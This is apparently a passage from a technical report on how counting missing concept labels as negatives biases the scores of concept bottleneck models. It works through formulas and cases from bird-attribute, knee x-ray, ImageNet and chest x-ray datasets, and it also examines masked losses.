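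Counting missing labels as negatives never raises the best score above *p(x)*, because *e(x)* cannot exceed 1. A score above 0.5 therefore still means that the concept is probably present. A score below 0.5 is much weaker evidence that the concept is absent, because when the recording rate is under 0.5, the best score stays below the threshold even for a belly that is unmistakably yellow.

Testing on the stored labels won't reveal the problem. In the example, "absent" matches 52 of the 100 stored labels and "present" matches 48, so the biased prediction scores slightly better, even though "present" is right for 80 of the birds. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty for a model that learns to tag passages of text with concepts from positive labels only. If the model correctly finds an unlabelled concept, the usual measures count it as a false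 positive.

### When the zeros do no harm

If annotators record every true case, *e(x)* is 1 and the score is *p(x)*. Hidden parts also cause no bias if the concept means "visible in this picture", because 0 is then the correct label.

The network learns the same score whether its users take "yellow belly" to mean that the bird has one or that the photograph shows one. Suppose the belly is completely hidden in a set of photographs, but an expert could be 95 per cent sure from the head that it is yellow. Annotators who mark only what they see record no yellow bellies in these photographs, so the score that best fits the labels is 0. That score is correct for what the photograph shows but 0.95 too low for whether the bird has a yellow belly. Renaming the output "visible yellow belly" would remove this bias without retraining, but only for hidden parts, not for unannotated ones.

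### One recording rate for every photograph

Suppose annotators correctly label a random 60 per cent of the photographs, and the missing labels are counted as negatives. Every score then shrinks to 0.6 times its true value. A belly that is more likely to be yellow still gets a higher score, so the ranking of photographs doesn't change.

Elkan and Noto (2008) proved in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* that dividing the scores by the recording rate corrects them in this case. For the yellow belly, dividing the score of 0.48 by the recording rate of 0.6 gives 0.8. A user who needs only a yes or no can instead lower the threshold from 0.5 to half the recording rate, which is 0.3 here.

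The hard part is finding the rate. Elkan and Noto recommend averaging the model's scores over held-out examples whose stored label is 1. They tested this on 500 positive and 1,000 negative artificial points, with a fifth of the positives labeled, and estimated the rate at 0.193. The true rate was 0.2.

Their proof assumes that each labelled example is unmistakably positive from its appearance, which is often untrue of bird photographs. If every photograph in the data resembled the 100 above, those with a stored 1 would have an average score of 0.48. Using this average as the recording rate would give a corrected score of 1, which is higher than the true value of 0.8.

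If the data contain only 1s and unexplained 0s, distinguishing missing labels from true negatives requires an outside assumption. When 24 per cent of photographs have a stored 1 for yellow belly, it may be that 24 per cent of the birds have yellow bellies and annotators recorded them all, or that 40 per cent do and annotators recorded 60 per cent of them. Bekker and Davis point out that it is impossible to tell which explanation is right from the labels alone. CUB provides more information because its certainty codes identify the answers where the worker could not see the part. For other datasets, someone could carefully relabel a random sample of photographs and count the true cases that the original labels missed.

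### When visibility gets into the score

A single rate is a poor description of hidden parts, since a belly that faces the camera has a much better chance of being recorded than one that faces away. Compare two photographs:

| Photograph | Probability of a yellow belly | Recording rate | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side view in poor light, species unclear | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Bird turned mostly away, head typical of a yellow-bellied species | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

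The second bird is much more likely to have a yellow belly, but the first gets twice the score. The order flips because the recording rates differ by a factor of about three and the probabilities by a factor of less than two. Dividing both scores by an average rate would leave them in the wrong order.

A varying rate doesn't always put the scores in the wrong order. Bekker and Davis describe the case in which obvious examples are recorded more often than doubtful ones, as when doctors miss diseases with few symptoms. If annotators recorded 90 per cent of yellow bellies in images where the probability of one was 0.9, and 50 per cent where it was 0.6, the scores would be 0.81 and 0.30, which are too far apart but in the right order. Pose can change the order because a bird's head may make a yellow belly nearly certain even when the annotator can't see the belly.

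Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, give an exact correction for when the recording rate for each photograph is known. At a rate of 0.6, each recorded positive represents 1/0.6, or about 1.67, true positives, of which 0.67 are among the zeros. Their loss therefore counts each recorded positive as 1.67 positives and subtracts 0.67 of a negative. In the example, the 48 recorded bellies count as 80 positives, the 52 zeros count as 20 negatives, and the best score is again 0.8.

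The method is sensitive to errors in the rate, particularly to rates set too low. If the rate is set to 0.8 instead of 0.6, the best score is 0.6. If it is set to 0.4, the 48 recorded bellies count as 120 positives out of 100 photographs, and training pushes the score towards 1. For photographs that hide the belly completely, the rate is 0 and the method has no recorded positives to reweight.

Learning the rates from the same data is harder still. Bekker and colleagues explain that if any photograph may have any rate, a missing 1 could be due to a low rate or to a low probability of the concept, and there is no way to tell which from the data. They therefore need to assume that the rate depends on fewer features than the concept does. For birds, one might assume that it depends only on pose, group the photographs by CUB's keypoint flags, and treat the rate as constant within each group. That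 seems reasonable for belly colour, though lighting and distance would also have to matter little. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) aims to test from the data whether a single constant rate is tenable, which would be worth knowing before dividing by such a rate.

### When the class gets into the score

The recording rate can also depend on the class the model must predict. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, OWLv2 looks only for the concepts listed for the image's class. A language model wrote these lists by naming each class's important features, usual surroundings and broader categories. For CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, the lists averaged about 17 concepts out of a vocabulary of 892, so the detector did not look for roughly 98 per cent of the vocabulary in any one picture.

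Suppose that "tree" is on the list for park benches but not on the list for buses, and that the detector finds 90 per cent of the trees it looks for. Three photographs show equally obvious trees. One clearly shows a bench, one clearly shows a bus, and in the third the main object is half out of the frame and is equally likely to be either. The scores for "tree" that best fit the labels are 0.9, 0 and 0.45. Because the trees are equally obvious, these differences come entirely from the class.

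Such a score can help a label predictor, because a high value for "tree" is strong evidence for a bench. This is a form of information leakage, in which a concept score carries information about the class beyond what the concept's name suggests. Class accuracy can therefore stay high even when the concept scores no longer reliably indicate whether the named concepts are present.

The problem is milder for the knee x-rays because the full reading depended on the overall grade. Of the ten concepts that Koh and colleagues used, radiologists assessed only the two for joint space narrowing in every participant, so the filled-in zeros affect the other eight. Their knee concept predictor minimises squared error instead of cross-entropy, but the best score is still the average of the stored values, so false zeros lower it in the same way.

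The number of false zeros is unknown. Radiologists use these features when they assign the overall grade, so some of the grade 1 knees presumably had slight changes despite their zero labels. If so, a low "bone spur" score partly reflects that the participant never had serious arthritis.

CUB's class-level labels need one addition to the formula, because they also contain false 1s. If *f(x)* is the probability that an absent concept is stored as present, the best score becomes

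$$p(x)\,e(x) + \bigl(1-p(x)\bigr)f(x)$$

For a species labelled "yellow belly", every photograph has a 1, so both rates are 1 whatever the individual bird looks like. For every other species, both are 0. The best score is then the probability that the bird belongs to one of the species labelled yellow. Hidden bellies no longer lower this score, but it now describes only the species.

### Rare concepts and extra weight on positives

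The score falls short by *p(x)* times *1 − e(x)*, so for a given recording rate the shortfall is small when *p(x)* is small. Rarity alone therefore doesn't enlarge the error in any one score. But a concept that is rare across the dataset can still be obvious in the few photographs that show it, and the scores for those photographs can fall short the most.

A predictor can score a rare concept far too low even when 96 per cent of the stored zeros are correct. For example, two concepts might each have labels for 1,000 photographs, with 4 per cent of the stored zeros wrong for each concept. If the common concept is present in 500 photographs, about 21 true cases are missing and the recording rate is 0.96. If the rare one is present in 50, about 40 are missing and the rate is 0.21. Assuming a constant rate for each concept, a photograph that unmistakably shows the concept would score 0.96 for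 the common one and 0.21 for the rare one.

Cole and colleagues add that human annotators often miss rare classes, so the recording rate may be lower for them. Missing labels also leave fewer positives to learn from. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Simple and Robust Loss Design for Multi-Label Learning with Missing Labels*, argue that this loss of positives worsens the existing surplus of negatives and makes models less likely to predict that a class is present. With a recording rate of 0.6, for example, a true ratio of 1 positive to 9 negatives becomes about 1 to 16.

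In extreme cases, counting missing labels as negatives removes the concept from the model. Koh and colleagues dropped knee features that were absent from at least 95 per cent of the training x-rays, which removed eight of the 18, including cysts. If they counted unassessed knees as lacking the feature, as they apparently did, a feature found in 12 per cent of assessed knees would be dropped if fewer than about 40 per cent of the knees had been assessed, because it would then be recorded in less than 5 per cent of all knees.

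The common response to rare positives is to give them more weight in the loss. Koh and colleagues did so on CUB, and *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* does the same for its own concepts. If each stored 1 counts *w* times, the best score becomes

$$q = \frac{w\,p(x)e(x)}{w\,p(x)e(x) + 1 - p(x)e(x)}$$

The table gives the results for a recording rate of 0.6. A weight of 9 corresponds to Koh and colleagues' average imbalance on CUB.

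| True probability | No extra weight | Weight 2.33 | Weight 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.55 |

A weight of 9 puts the likely yellow belly back above the threshold, but it also puts a belly with only a 20 per cent chance of being yellow above it. A weight of 2.33 corrects the threshold for this recording rate, although the scores still aren't the true probabilities. Choosing that weight requires knowing the recording rate, whereas the usual weights come from the ratio of stored 0s to stored 1s.

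According to Bekker and Davis, when the recording rate is constant, those usual weights make the model predict "present" whenever the concept is more likely in this photograph than in an average one. This is equivalent to a 50% threshold only if half of all photographs have the concept. A single weight per concept also can't correct the ranking of photographs. With a weight of 9, the side view scores 0.92 and the turned bird 0.78, which is still the wrong order.

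Lowering the weight of the doubtful 0s is more precise, if the dataset identifies them. Suppose that 40 of the 100 belly labels are missing regardless of colour, which leaves 48 1s and 12 genuine 0s. If each missing label counts as a 0 with a weight of 0.1, the weight that Saralajew and colleagues gave to "not visible", the best score is 48 out of 64, or 0.75. A weight of zero would leave the missing labels out of the loss. But if a pose always hides the belly, all 100 labels are missing, and the best score is 0 for any weight above zero because there are no 1s.

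### What the label predictor receives

A 0 for "yellow belly" can mean either "absent" or "unknown", and the label predictor has to treat both as the same evidence. For example, a dataset might contain 100 photographs of warblers, 90 of which have yellow bellies, and 100 of sparrows, 10 of which do. The belly is visible in 60 per cent of the photographs, regardless of species or belly colour.

With the true value of the concept for every bird, a linear label predictor would learn

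$$\text{score for warbler} = -2.20 + 4.39\,c$$

where *c* is 1 for a yellow belly and 0 otherwise. The score is the logarithm of the odds, so *c* = 1 gives a 90 per cent chance of a warbler and *c* = 0 gives 10 per cent. When hidden bellies also count as 0, the predictor learns

$$\text{score for warbler} = -0.71 + 2.91\,c$$

A yellow belly still gives 90 per cent, but a 0 now gives 33 per cent.

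| What the 0 stands for | Warblers | Sparrows | Correct chance of a warbler | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belly seen, not yellow | 6 | 54 | 10% | 33% |
| Belly hidden | 40 | 40 | 50% | 33% |

The prediction is wrong in both cases. If a person sees a grey belly and corrects the concept to 0, the model still gives the warbler too high a probability. If the belly is hidden, its absence from the photograph raises the probability the model gives the sparrow.

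Other concepts can help the label predictor tell a hidden concept from an absent one. Suppose that every belly that isn't yellow is grey, and that "grey belly" has its own column. A hidden belly then has a 0 in both columns, while a visible grey one has a 1 in the second, so a linear predictor can learn the correct probabilities for all three cases. CUB's colour questions help in this way, but only partly, because the filter keeps only six of the 15 belly colours. Bone spurs have no such second column, because the x-ray data have no column for "looked and found none".

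*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* avoids part of the problem by setting all negative concept values to zero before matching an image to a class, partly because a negative value may mean either that the concept is negated or that it isn't there. A negative value for "yellow belly" then adds nothing to any class's match, so a hidden belly no longer counts directly against the warbler. The drawback is that a clearly grey belly doesn't count directly against it either.

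The warbler example describes independent training. In sequential training, Koh and colleagues pass the predicted concept scores to the label predictor as log-odds. If the recording rate is a constant 0.6, the label predictor can partly adapt by giving more weight to small differences between low scores. But scores above 0.6 will be rare in its training data, so a person who corrects "yellow belly" to 1 gives it a value outside its training range. If the rate varies with pose, the same low score can come from a visible grey belly or a hidden yellow one.

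The scores on the training photographs may be even lower than *p(x)e(x)*, because a large network can memorise individual labels. Zhang and colleagues trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, with only 40 per cent of the labels left. Early in training, some of the missing labels scored noticeably higher than the true negatives, but by the end the two groups had similar scores.

In joint training the formula is only approximate, because the class loss also affects the concept scores. Koh and colleagues gave the concept losses a weight of only 0.01 on CUB, so the class loss can move a score well away from the stored labels if that improves the species prediction.

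For the concept predictor trained on its own, without extra weights, the cases are as follows.

| Why the label is missing | Meaning of the concept | Bias? | Does the ranking survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pose hides the part | Visible in the picture | No | Yes |
| The pose hides the part | True of the bird | Yes | Within one pose, but not reliably between poses |
| Labels are lost at one constant rate | Either | Yes, but dividing by the rate repairs it | Yes |
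| Annotators miss doubtful cases more often | Either | Yes | Yes, if the rate rises with the probability |
| Nobody looked, depending on the class | Either | Yes, where the concept is present | Not reliably between classes |
| Radiologists skipped people without clear arthritis | True of the knee | Only if the skipped knees had the feature | Not reliably, if they did |

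## What happened when models were trained with missing concepts counted as absent?

False zeros, which mark a concept as absent when it is present, lower the concept's score in proportion to how many true cases went unrecorded. Researchers have trained models on false zeros in datasets of knee x-rays, everyday photographs and chest x-rays, and some have deleted known labels to measure the effect. Class accuracy often barely changed, even where the concept scores changed a great deal.

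### Knee x-rays

Koh and colleagues trained their knee models to predict the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which runs from 0 for no arthritis to 4 for severe arthritis. Their data cover 4,172 patients at five visits over four years, and each of the 36,369 data points is one knee at one visit. Patients who never reached grade 2 in either knee did not get the detailed reading, and have a 0 recorded for bone spurs and most other features.

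The zeros filled in for missing concepts partly encode the grade. Koh and colleagues merged grades 0 and 1, so all x-rays of a patient without the detailed reading fall into the new lowest class. A filled-in zero therefore always comes with that class, even if the knee has a small bone spur.

The zeros also depend on things outside the x-ray. Suppose two patients have the same slight spur on a grade 1 left knee at the first visit, and three years later one of them reaches grade 2 in the right knee. That patient qualifies for the detailed reading, so a radiologist can record the spur on the left knee, while the other patient's spur becomes a 0. The concept predictor receives two similar x-rays with different labels and learns a value in between. In independent training, the label predictor receives the stored concept labels, where a recorded spur is a sign that the patient has arthritis in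 some knee at some time.

On the merged scale from 0 to 3, the sequential and joint models had a typical error (root mean squared error) of 0.42 grades, against 0.44 for an ordinary network. On the concepts, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the typical error was about 0.53. But the test x-rays contain the same filled-in zeros, so a model that misses a spur in an unread knee is scored as correct. Merging the grades also hides some of the damage, because the unread knees most likely to have a spur are those of grade 1, and the models no longer have to tell them from healthy knees.

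Koh and colleagues did not train a comparison model with the unread entries left blank, so the size of the harm is unknown. The existing data allow a partial check, because some knees of grade 0 or 1 were read in full when the patient's other knee or another visit qualified. The share of these knees with bone spurs would be a rough upper limit on the share among unread knees, since patients who have arthritis elsewhere, or develop it later, probably have more spurs.

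### A direct comparison on ImageNet

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* includes the comparison that the knee study lacks. Its ImageNet model learns from 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 classes, and the detector OWLv2 checks each picture only for the concepts listed for its class. The researchers trained one version with every unchecked concept labelled 0 and another with those entries left out of the loss. Both versions used the same 4,751 concepts and the same training settings.

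| Treatment of unqueried concepts | Class accuracy | Accuracy after removing them from the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as absent | 81.91% | 86.46% |
| Left out of the loss | 81.44% | 80.86% |

The version with the zeros scored 0.47 percentage points higher, a difference of about 235 of the 50,000 test pictures. The paper does not report how much this difference varied across repeated runs, so it may be due to chance.

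The concept scores differed much more. When the missing entries were left out of the loss rather than counted as absent, an average of 106 more unqueried concepts per picture scored above 0.5. Some of these concepts are probably present. In the paper's human audit of 151 pictures, reviewers agreed with 90.7 per cent of the positive OWLv2 labels they checked. They also judged 72.9 per cent of the sampled high-scoring concepts outside the class's list to be present, although all of these are labelled 0.

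If the 106 extra concepts were as reliable as the ones in the audit, about 77 of them would be in the picture and 29 would be false alarms. The paper does not claim this, and notes that higher scores alone do not prove that the concepts are there. The audit also does not give the share of false zeros among all unqueried concepts, because it sampled concepts with high scores, while most of the 4,751 concepts are truly absent from any one picture.

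### What the jump to 86.46 per cent can show

For the right-hand column, the researchers removed the scores of all unqueried concepts from the finished models and classified the pictures again. Which concepts are unqueried depends on the picture's class, and the paper defines the lists by the true class label, so the removal step appears to use the answer that the model is supposed to predict. The paper describes the test as diagnostic and cautions that it depends on the annotations, so users could not expect 86.46 per cent accuracy on new pictures.

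One of the paper's examples shows how the true class could help. The model mistook a picture for a barbershop because it gave a high score to "a sign that says barbershop", although no such sign was visible. If the true class was, say, barber chair, and its list doesn't include the sign, then removing the unqueried concepts also removes the cause of the mistake.

The jump shows that, in the version trained with zeros, scores for concepts outside the true class's list did more harm than good. This is expected, because the zeros tied high scores for a concept to the classes that list it, so a high score outside the true class's list often pointed to a wrong class.

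The version trained without those zeros received the same hint, yet its accuracy fell by 0.58 points. Although this net change was small, 30.63 per cent of the predictions changed. Only 18.56 per cent had been wrong before, so at least 12.07 per cent of all pictures must have gone from right to wrong. Since the net loss was 0.58 points, at least 11.49 per cent must have gone from wrong to right. The removal thus corrected at least six in ten of this version's errors, but it made a slightly larger number of correct predictions wrong. Those predictions had evidently relied on the unqueried concepts.

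In a harsher test, the researchers also removed the scores of concepts that OWLv2 was queried for but did not detect, leaving only the scores of detected concepts. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 81.74 to 50.73 per cent. OWLv2 may have missed concepts that were in the pictures, or the model may have relied on concepts that were absent, and the test does not show which. If OWLv2 missed them, skipping unqueried concepts in the loss would not help, because these concepts were queried and their zeros stay in the training data.

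### Chest x-rays: "uncertain" and "unmentioned"

Labels for chest x-rays usually come from radiologists' original reports. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) contains 224,316 chest x-rays from 65,240 patients, with labels for 14 observations. A program searches the summary section of each report and enters 1 for a finding the radiologist reports as present, 0 for one the radiologist rules out, "u" for an uncertain one and a blank for one the summary doesn't mention.

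Irvin and colleagues compared five ways of handling the uncertain labels: leaving them out of the loss, counting them as absent, counting them as present, replacing them with an earlier model's predictions, and training the network to predict "uncertain" as a third answer. Three radiologists then labelled 200 validation studies from the images themselves. The table gives each model's AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a random x-ray with the finding higher than a random one without it.

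| Treatment of "uncertain" | Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | Consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material) | Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the loss | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 | 0.934 | 0.928 |
| Absent | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.931 |
| Present | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.899 | 0.941 | 0.934 |
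| Model's prediction | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.939 | 0.935 | 0.932 |
| Third answer | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.937 | 0.928 | 0.936 |

For each finding, the researchers compared the best way of handling uncertain labels with the worst. Only two differences were statistically significant. For atelectasis, counting uncertain cases as present worked better than counting them as absent. For cardiomegaly, treating "uncertain" as a third answer worked better than leaving the uncertain labels out.

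Irvin and colleagues attribute the differences to what radiologists tend to mean by uncertain wording. A radiologist who writes "possible atelectasis" usually thinks it is present, so labeling it 0 is usually wrong. Many reports also contain the phrase "atelectasis versus consolidation", and a panel of radiologists who looked at such x-rays often concluded that they showed atelectasis and not consolidation. The same wording can therefore call for a 1 for one finding and a 0 for another. Uncertain mentions of an enlarged heart were mostly borderline cases, so a model that skips them is trained on few of the hardest x-rays.

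*Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images* (2025) still refers to these five treatments, but it describes the first as discarding every x-ray with any uncertain label, whereas Irvin and colleagues skip only the uncertain label.

None of the five treatments deals with blanks. Seven of the 14 observations are blank in the sample report that Irvin and colleagues print, but in their summary of the training data, the positive, uncertain and negative cases of each finding add up to all 187,641 studies. They therefore appear to have counted blanks as negative. If so, all five models share the same assumed negatives, and comparing the models cannot show how much those negatives hurt performance.

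### How often is an unmentioned finding present?

In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists re-examine CheXpert x-rays and compared their findings with the original reports. A finding counted as present if either radiologist thought it was definitely or probably there. The recording rates in the table are calculated from the paper's counts.

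| Finding | Present on the x-ray | Of these, not in the report | Recording rate | Present when the report omits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 142 | 16 | 0.89 | 16 of 81 (20%) |
| Atelectasis | 55 | 21 | 0.62 | 21 of 213 (10%) |
| Cardiomegaly | 32 | 14 | 0.56 | 14 of 195 (7%) |

For enlarged heart, counting blanks as zeros would be correct for 93 per cent of the blanks, but it would mislabel 44 per cent of the true cases as absent. If every true case were equally likely to be mislabelled, a model trained on these labels would give an unmistakably enlarged heart a score of about 0.56. For pleural effusion, the score would be 0.89, which should do little harm.

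These rates are rough. With only 32 enlarged hearts, the share omitted could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 61 per cent. Some omissions may be disagreements between radiologists, since one radiologist's "probably" was enough to count a finding as present. But Kobayashi and colleagues counted a mention anywhere in the findings or the summary, while the CheXpert program reads only the summary, so it may miss more.

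Radiologists have good reasons for leaving findings out of a report. If a doctor in intensive care orders an x-ray to check the position of a tube, the report may not mention that the heart is slightly enlarged. *CLEAR* (2025), a framework for checking radiology reports, notes that radiologists often don't state negative findings either. It uses a separate flag for whether the report mentions a finding at all. *MOSAIC* (2025), which covers six chest x-ray datasets, found that explicit negatives were uncommon in their labels.

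*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compares labels from images with labels from reports for 650 x-rays. People who worked from the images gave every x-ray a label for pleural effusion. One annotator who worked from the reports gave only 195 x-rays a label for pleural effusion and 129 a label for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung caused by leaking air). A developer who doesn't count blanks as negatives may therefore have few negatives for some findings, which helps explain why developers still count them.

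Kobayashi and colleagues also ran a controlled test, but their model wrote reports instead of predicting concept scores. They took x-rays with confirmed labels for pleural effusion or cardiomegaly, half of them positive, and deleted the finding from the reports of 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the positive cases. They trained MedGemma, a medical language model that accepts images, on pairs of reports that differed only in whether they mentioned the finding.

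When unmentioned findings were counted as absent during training, the model reported a smaller share of true cases with each increase in the deletion rate. With a correction for missing positives, it still reported 76 to 77 per cent of true cases at the highest rate. The correction used the true share of positives, which a user would normally have to estimate.

The deletions in this test were random. In the original reports, though, the omitted enlarged hearts looked different from the recorded ones in a statistical test, so a single recording rate doesn't describe them. Training with the correction recovered no more of the omitted enlarged hearts than the same training without it.

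### Deleting labels on purpose

A concept predictor does the same job as a multi-label classifier, which gives a yes or no for each of many labels. Researchers who study such classifiers often delete known labels to see how much worse the classifier performs. Cole and colleagues studied an extreme case in which each training image keeps one positive label and no other labels, positive or negative. *Adaptive Gradient Calibration for Single-Positive Multi-Label Learning* (2025) explains that the missing labels can't be left out of the loss in this case, because a model trained without negative examples ends up predicting "present" for every label. The usual starting point is to count every missing label as absent.

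*Label Structure Preserving Contrastive Embedding for Multi-Label Learning with Missing Labels* (2022) reports how much performance drops when missing labels are counted as absent, using two collections of everyday photographs, VOC and NUS-WIDE. Mean average precision measures how well the model ranks images for each label. F1 measures the quality of its yes-or-no decisions, here averaged over the labels. The share of positive labels left after the deletion follows from the average number per training image, which *Acknowledging the Unknown for Multi-label Learning with Single Positive Labels* (2022) gives as 1.46 for VOC and 1.89 for NUS-WIDE.

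| | VOC (20 labels) | NUS-WIDE (81 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive labels that survive | 68% | 53% |
| Stored zeros that are false | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| Mean average precision, all labels | 89.0 | 60.6 |
| Mean average precision, one label per image | 85.6 | 51.7 |
| F1, all labels | 83.3 | 59.1 |
| F1, one label per image | 77.4 | 30.9 |

Performance fell only slightly on VOC. On NUS-WIDE, the F1 score fell by almost half, although a smaller share of its zeros was false. The recording rate (the share of present labels that were recorded) explains this better than the share of false zeros. At a rate of 0.53, even an unmistakable label scores barely above the usual threshold of 0.5, and less certain labels fall below it. The ranking is less affected because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

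Results with the Hill loss, which Zhang and colleagues designed for missing labels, support this reading. This loss gives less weight to a label of "absent" when the model predicts that the concept is very likely present. On NUS-WIDE it raised F1 from 30.9 to 54.1, close to the 59.1 reached with all labels, but it raised mean average precision only from 51.7 to 55.0. Most of the lost yes-or-no accuracy therefore seems to come from scores that are too low, which a better loss can largely correct, but the poorer ranking is harder to repair.

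Cole and colleagues include CUB among the four datasets in their experiments, and the deletion there is far more severe. *Acknowledging the Unknown* reports that a training photograph has an average of 31.4 positive labels out of 312. Only about 3 per cent of these positives are kept, and about one in ten stored zeros is false. By the formula, a plainly visible yellow belly would score near 0.03. No ordinary CUB pipeline loses so many labels, but a vocabulary of thousands of concepts with a few positive labels per image could come close.

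Random deletion is also a milder problem than the omissions people make. An annotator who names one thing in a photograph tends to name the most prominent, so small or half-hidden things lose their labels more often than they would under random deletion. *Seeing Beyond the Obvious* (2026) addresses the case where the only remaining label is a salient one.

### Why class accuracy can hide the harm

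In the knee and ImageNet data, the zeros correlate with the class, so a model that learns them also learns something about the class. Another reason is that most concepts in a large vocabulary are not needed. The ImageNet model uses at most five concepts at a time to compare a picture with each class. With only the three most important concepts for each prediction, it classified 79.16 per cent of the pictures correctly, compared with 81.74 per cent normally.

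The researchers also ranked the 4,751 concepts by importance and removed all but the top 2,000 from the finished model. Accuracy was 81.75 per cent, no lower than before. Removing a concept has the same effect as scoring it zero for every picture, which is the most damage false zeros could do to it. More than half of the concepts could therefore be useless for describing the pictures without lowering class accuracy.

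Losing concepts reduces class accuracy more when the vocabulary is small. The same paper's model for CUB has 370 concepts, and its accuracy fell from 76.46 per cent to 68.43 per cent with 300 of them and to 48.62 per cent with 200. False zeros that wipe out concepts on CUB should therefore be easier to notice in the class results, unless the zeros correlate with species.

Measuring concept accuracy helps only if the test labels come from someone who checked the images. Irvin and colleagues had radiologists label their validation and test x-rays from the images. They criticised ChestX-ray14, then the most commonly used collection, because a program had extracted its test labels from radiology reports.

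## What does leaving missing labels out of the loss achieve?

A masked loss skips missing labels, so a photograph with no answer for "yellow belly" doesn't affect the loss for that concept. This avoids the false zeros that come from treating missing labels as absent concepts, but the remaining labels may be an unrepresentative sample, and a part that is always hidden may have no labels.

### The formula and its divisor

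For image *i* and concept *k*, let the mask *m* be 1 if the entry has a label and 0 if it doesn't. The masked loss is

$$\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{k} m_{ik}\,L(p_{ik}, c_{ik})$$

where *L* is the binary cross-entropy for the predicted score *p* and the stored label *c*. A mask of 0 removes the term, so it makes no difference what number the file holds for a missing label. The divisor *Z* can be the number of all entries or the number of labelled ones.

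Suppose a program trains on 16 images at a time with five concepts, which makes 80 entries. Only 20 have labels, and their losses add up to 12. Dividing by all 80 entries gives a concept loss of 0.15, while dividing by the 20 labelled ones gives 0.6. For a concept predictor trained on its own, this choice mostly changes the size of the training steps. In joint training, it also changes the balance between the concept loss and the class loss. If the program divides by all entries, the concept loss shrinks as labels become scarcer, so the class loss has more influence on the concept scores. Dividing by the labelled entries prevents this shrinkage but gives each label more influence, including the wrong ones.

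Neither divisor gives a rarely labelled concept more relative influence. If 15 of the 20 labels are for one concept and five are for another, the first has three times as many terms in the sum whatever the divisor. To give both the same influence, the program has to average the loss within each concept first and then across concepts. Each label for the rarer concept then counts three times as much as a label for the other, so an annotation error in one of them does more damage.

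### Two current uses

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* leaves missing labels out of the loss because labelling every image for every concept would cost too much. Its ImageNet model has 2,648 concepts, and GPT-4.1, a commercial language model that accepts images, labels at most 1,000 images for each, fewer than one in a thousand. If a concept were present in 10,000 images and unlabelled images were counted as "absent", at most 10 per cent of those 10,000 would be recorded as having the concept. With the missing labels left out, the model classified 72.18 per cent of the test images correctly using about five concepts per decision, against 76.15 per cent for the ordinary network it was built from.

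This pipeline averages the loss over all labelled entries. Most concepts have about 1,000 labels, so they count about equally. A concept that the program can find in only 100 images gets about 200 labels, half of them for images chosen as likely negatives, so it has a fifth of the usual influence.

The second use comes from medicine. *ConceptM3oE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) classifies brain tumours, mainly from 199 microscope slides of young patients' tissue. GPT-4 reads the pathology report for each slide and grades five tissue features, such as necrosis (dead tissue) and cellularity (how densely the cells are packed). If the report doesn't mention a feature, GPT-4 enters "not mentioned" and the loss skips it. Five more concepts come from laboratory stains for particular markers, and the loss skips any stain the laboratory did not perform.

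The mask depends on GPT-4 reading the reports correctly. If it misses the words "no necrosis", the loss skips a genuine negative. Wang and colleagues checked 20 reports by hand. Agreement with a pathologist was above 85 per cent for cellularity and necrosis, but only 70 to 75 per cent for cell division and variation in cell shape.

They divide the loss by the number of labelled entries in each batch of 16 slides, plus a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. An appendix has a second version that divides by the number of features mentioned in a single report. Under that version, necrosis counts five times as much in a report that mentions nothing else as in one that mentions all five features. The batch version seems preferable, because a report that mentions fewer features is not obviously better evidence.

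We learn little from either use about what the mask itself contributes. The main experiments with the ImageNet model compare it with other kinds of CBM, all of which differ in more than the mask. Wang and colleagues varied the arrangement of the concepts, the weight of the concept loss and the types of input, but not the mask. Their macro-F1 also had standard deviations of 11 to 15 percentage points across test splits, so they could have detected only a large effect. The closest thing to a direct test is still the ImageNet comparison of assumed negatives with masked entries, where class accuracy hardly changed but the concept scores changed a lot.

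### What a masked score means

The effect on the concept scores can be calculated. As before, *p(x)* is the true probability of the concept for an image *x*, and *e(x)* is the recording rate. Write *a(x)* for the probability that an absent concept gets the label "absent". Assume that no label is wrong. The average masked loss for a score *q* is then proportional to

$$-\,p(x)e(x)\,\log q \;-\; \bigl(1-p(x)\bigr)a(x)\,\log(1-q)$$

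and the score that minimises it is

$$q=\frac{p(x)e(x)}{p(x)e(x)+\bigl(1-p(x)\bigr)a(x)}$$

This is the probability that the concept is present in a *labelled* image that looks like this one. If the two labelling rates are equal, they cancel and the score is *p(x)*.

In the earlier example, 80 of the 100 similar photographs show yellow bellies. If annotators label 60 per cent of the yellow bellies and 90 per cent of the others, perhaps because they hesitate between yellow and buff and skip the question, there are 48 labels of "present", 18 of "absent" and 34 blanks. The masked score is 48 out of 66, or 0.73, while counting the blanks as "absent" would give 0.48. The true proportion is 0.80, so masking removes most of the error but not all of it.

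Masking introduces no bias if, for a given image, the chance that a concept is labelled doesn't depend on its true value, as with the ducks on water. The water is part of the network's input, and among photographs of floating ducks the remaining labels are still a fair sample.

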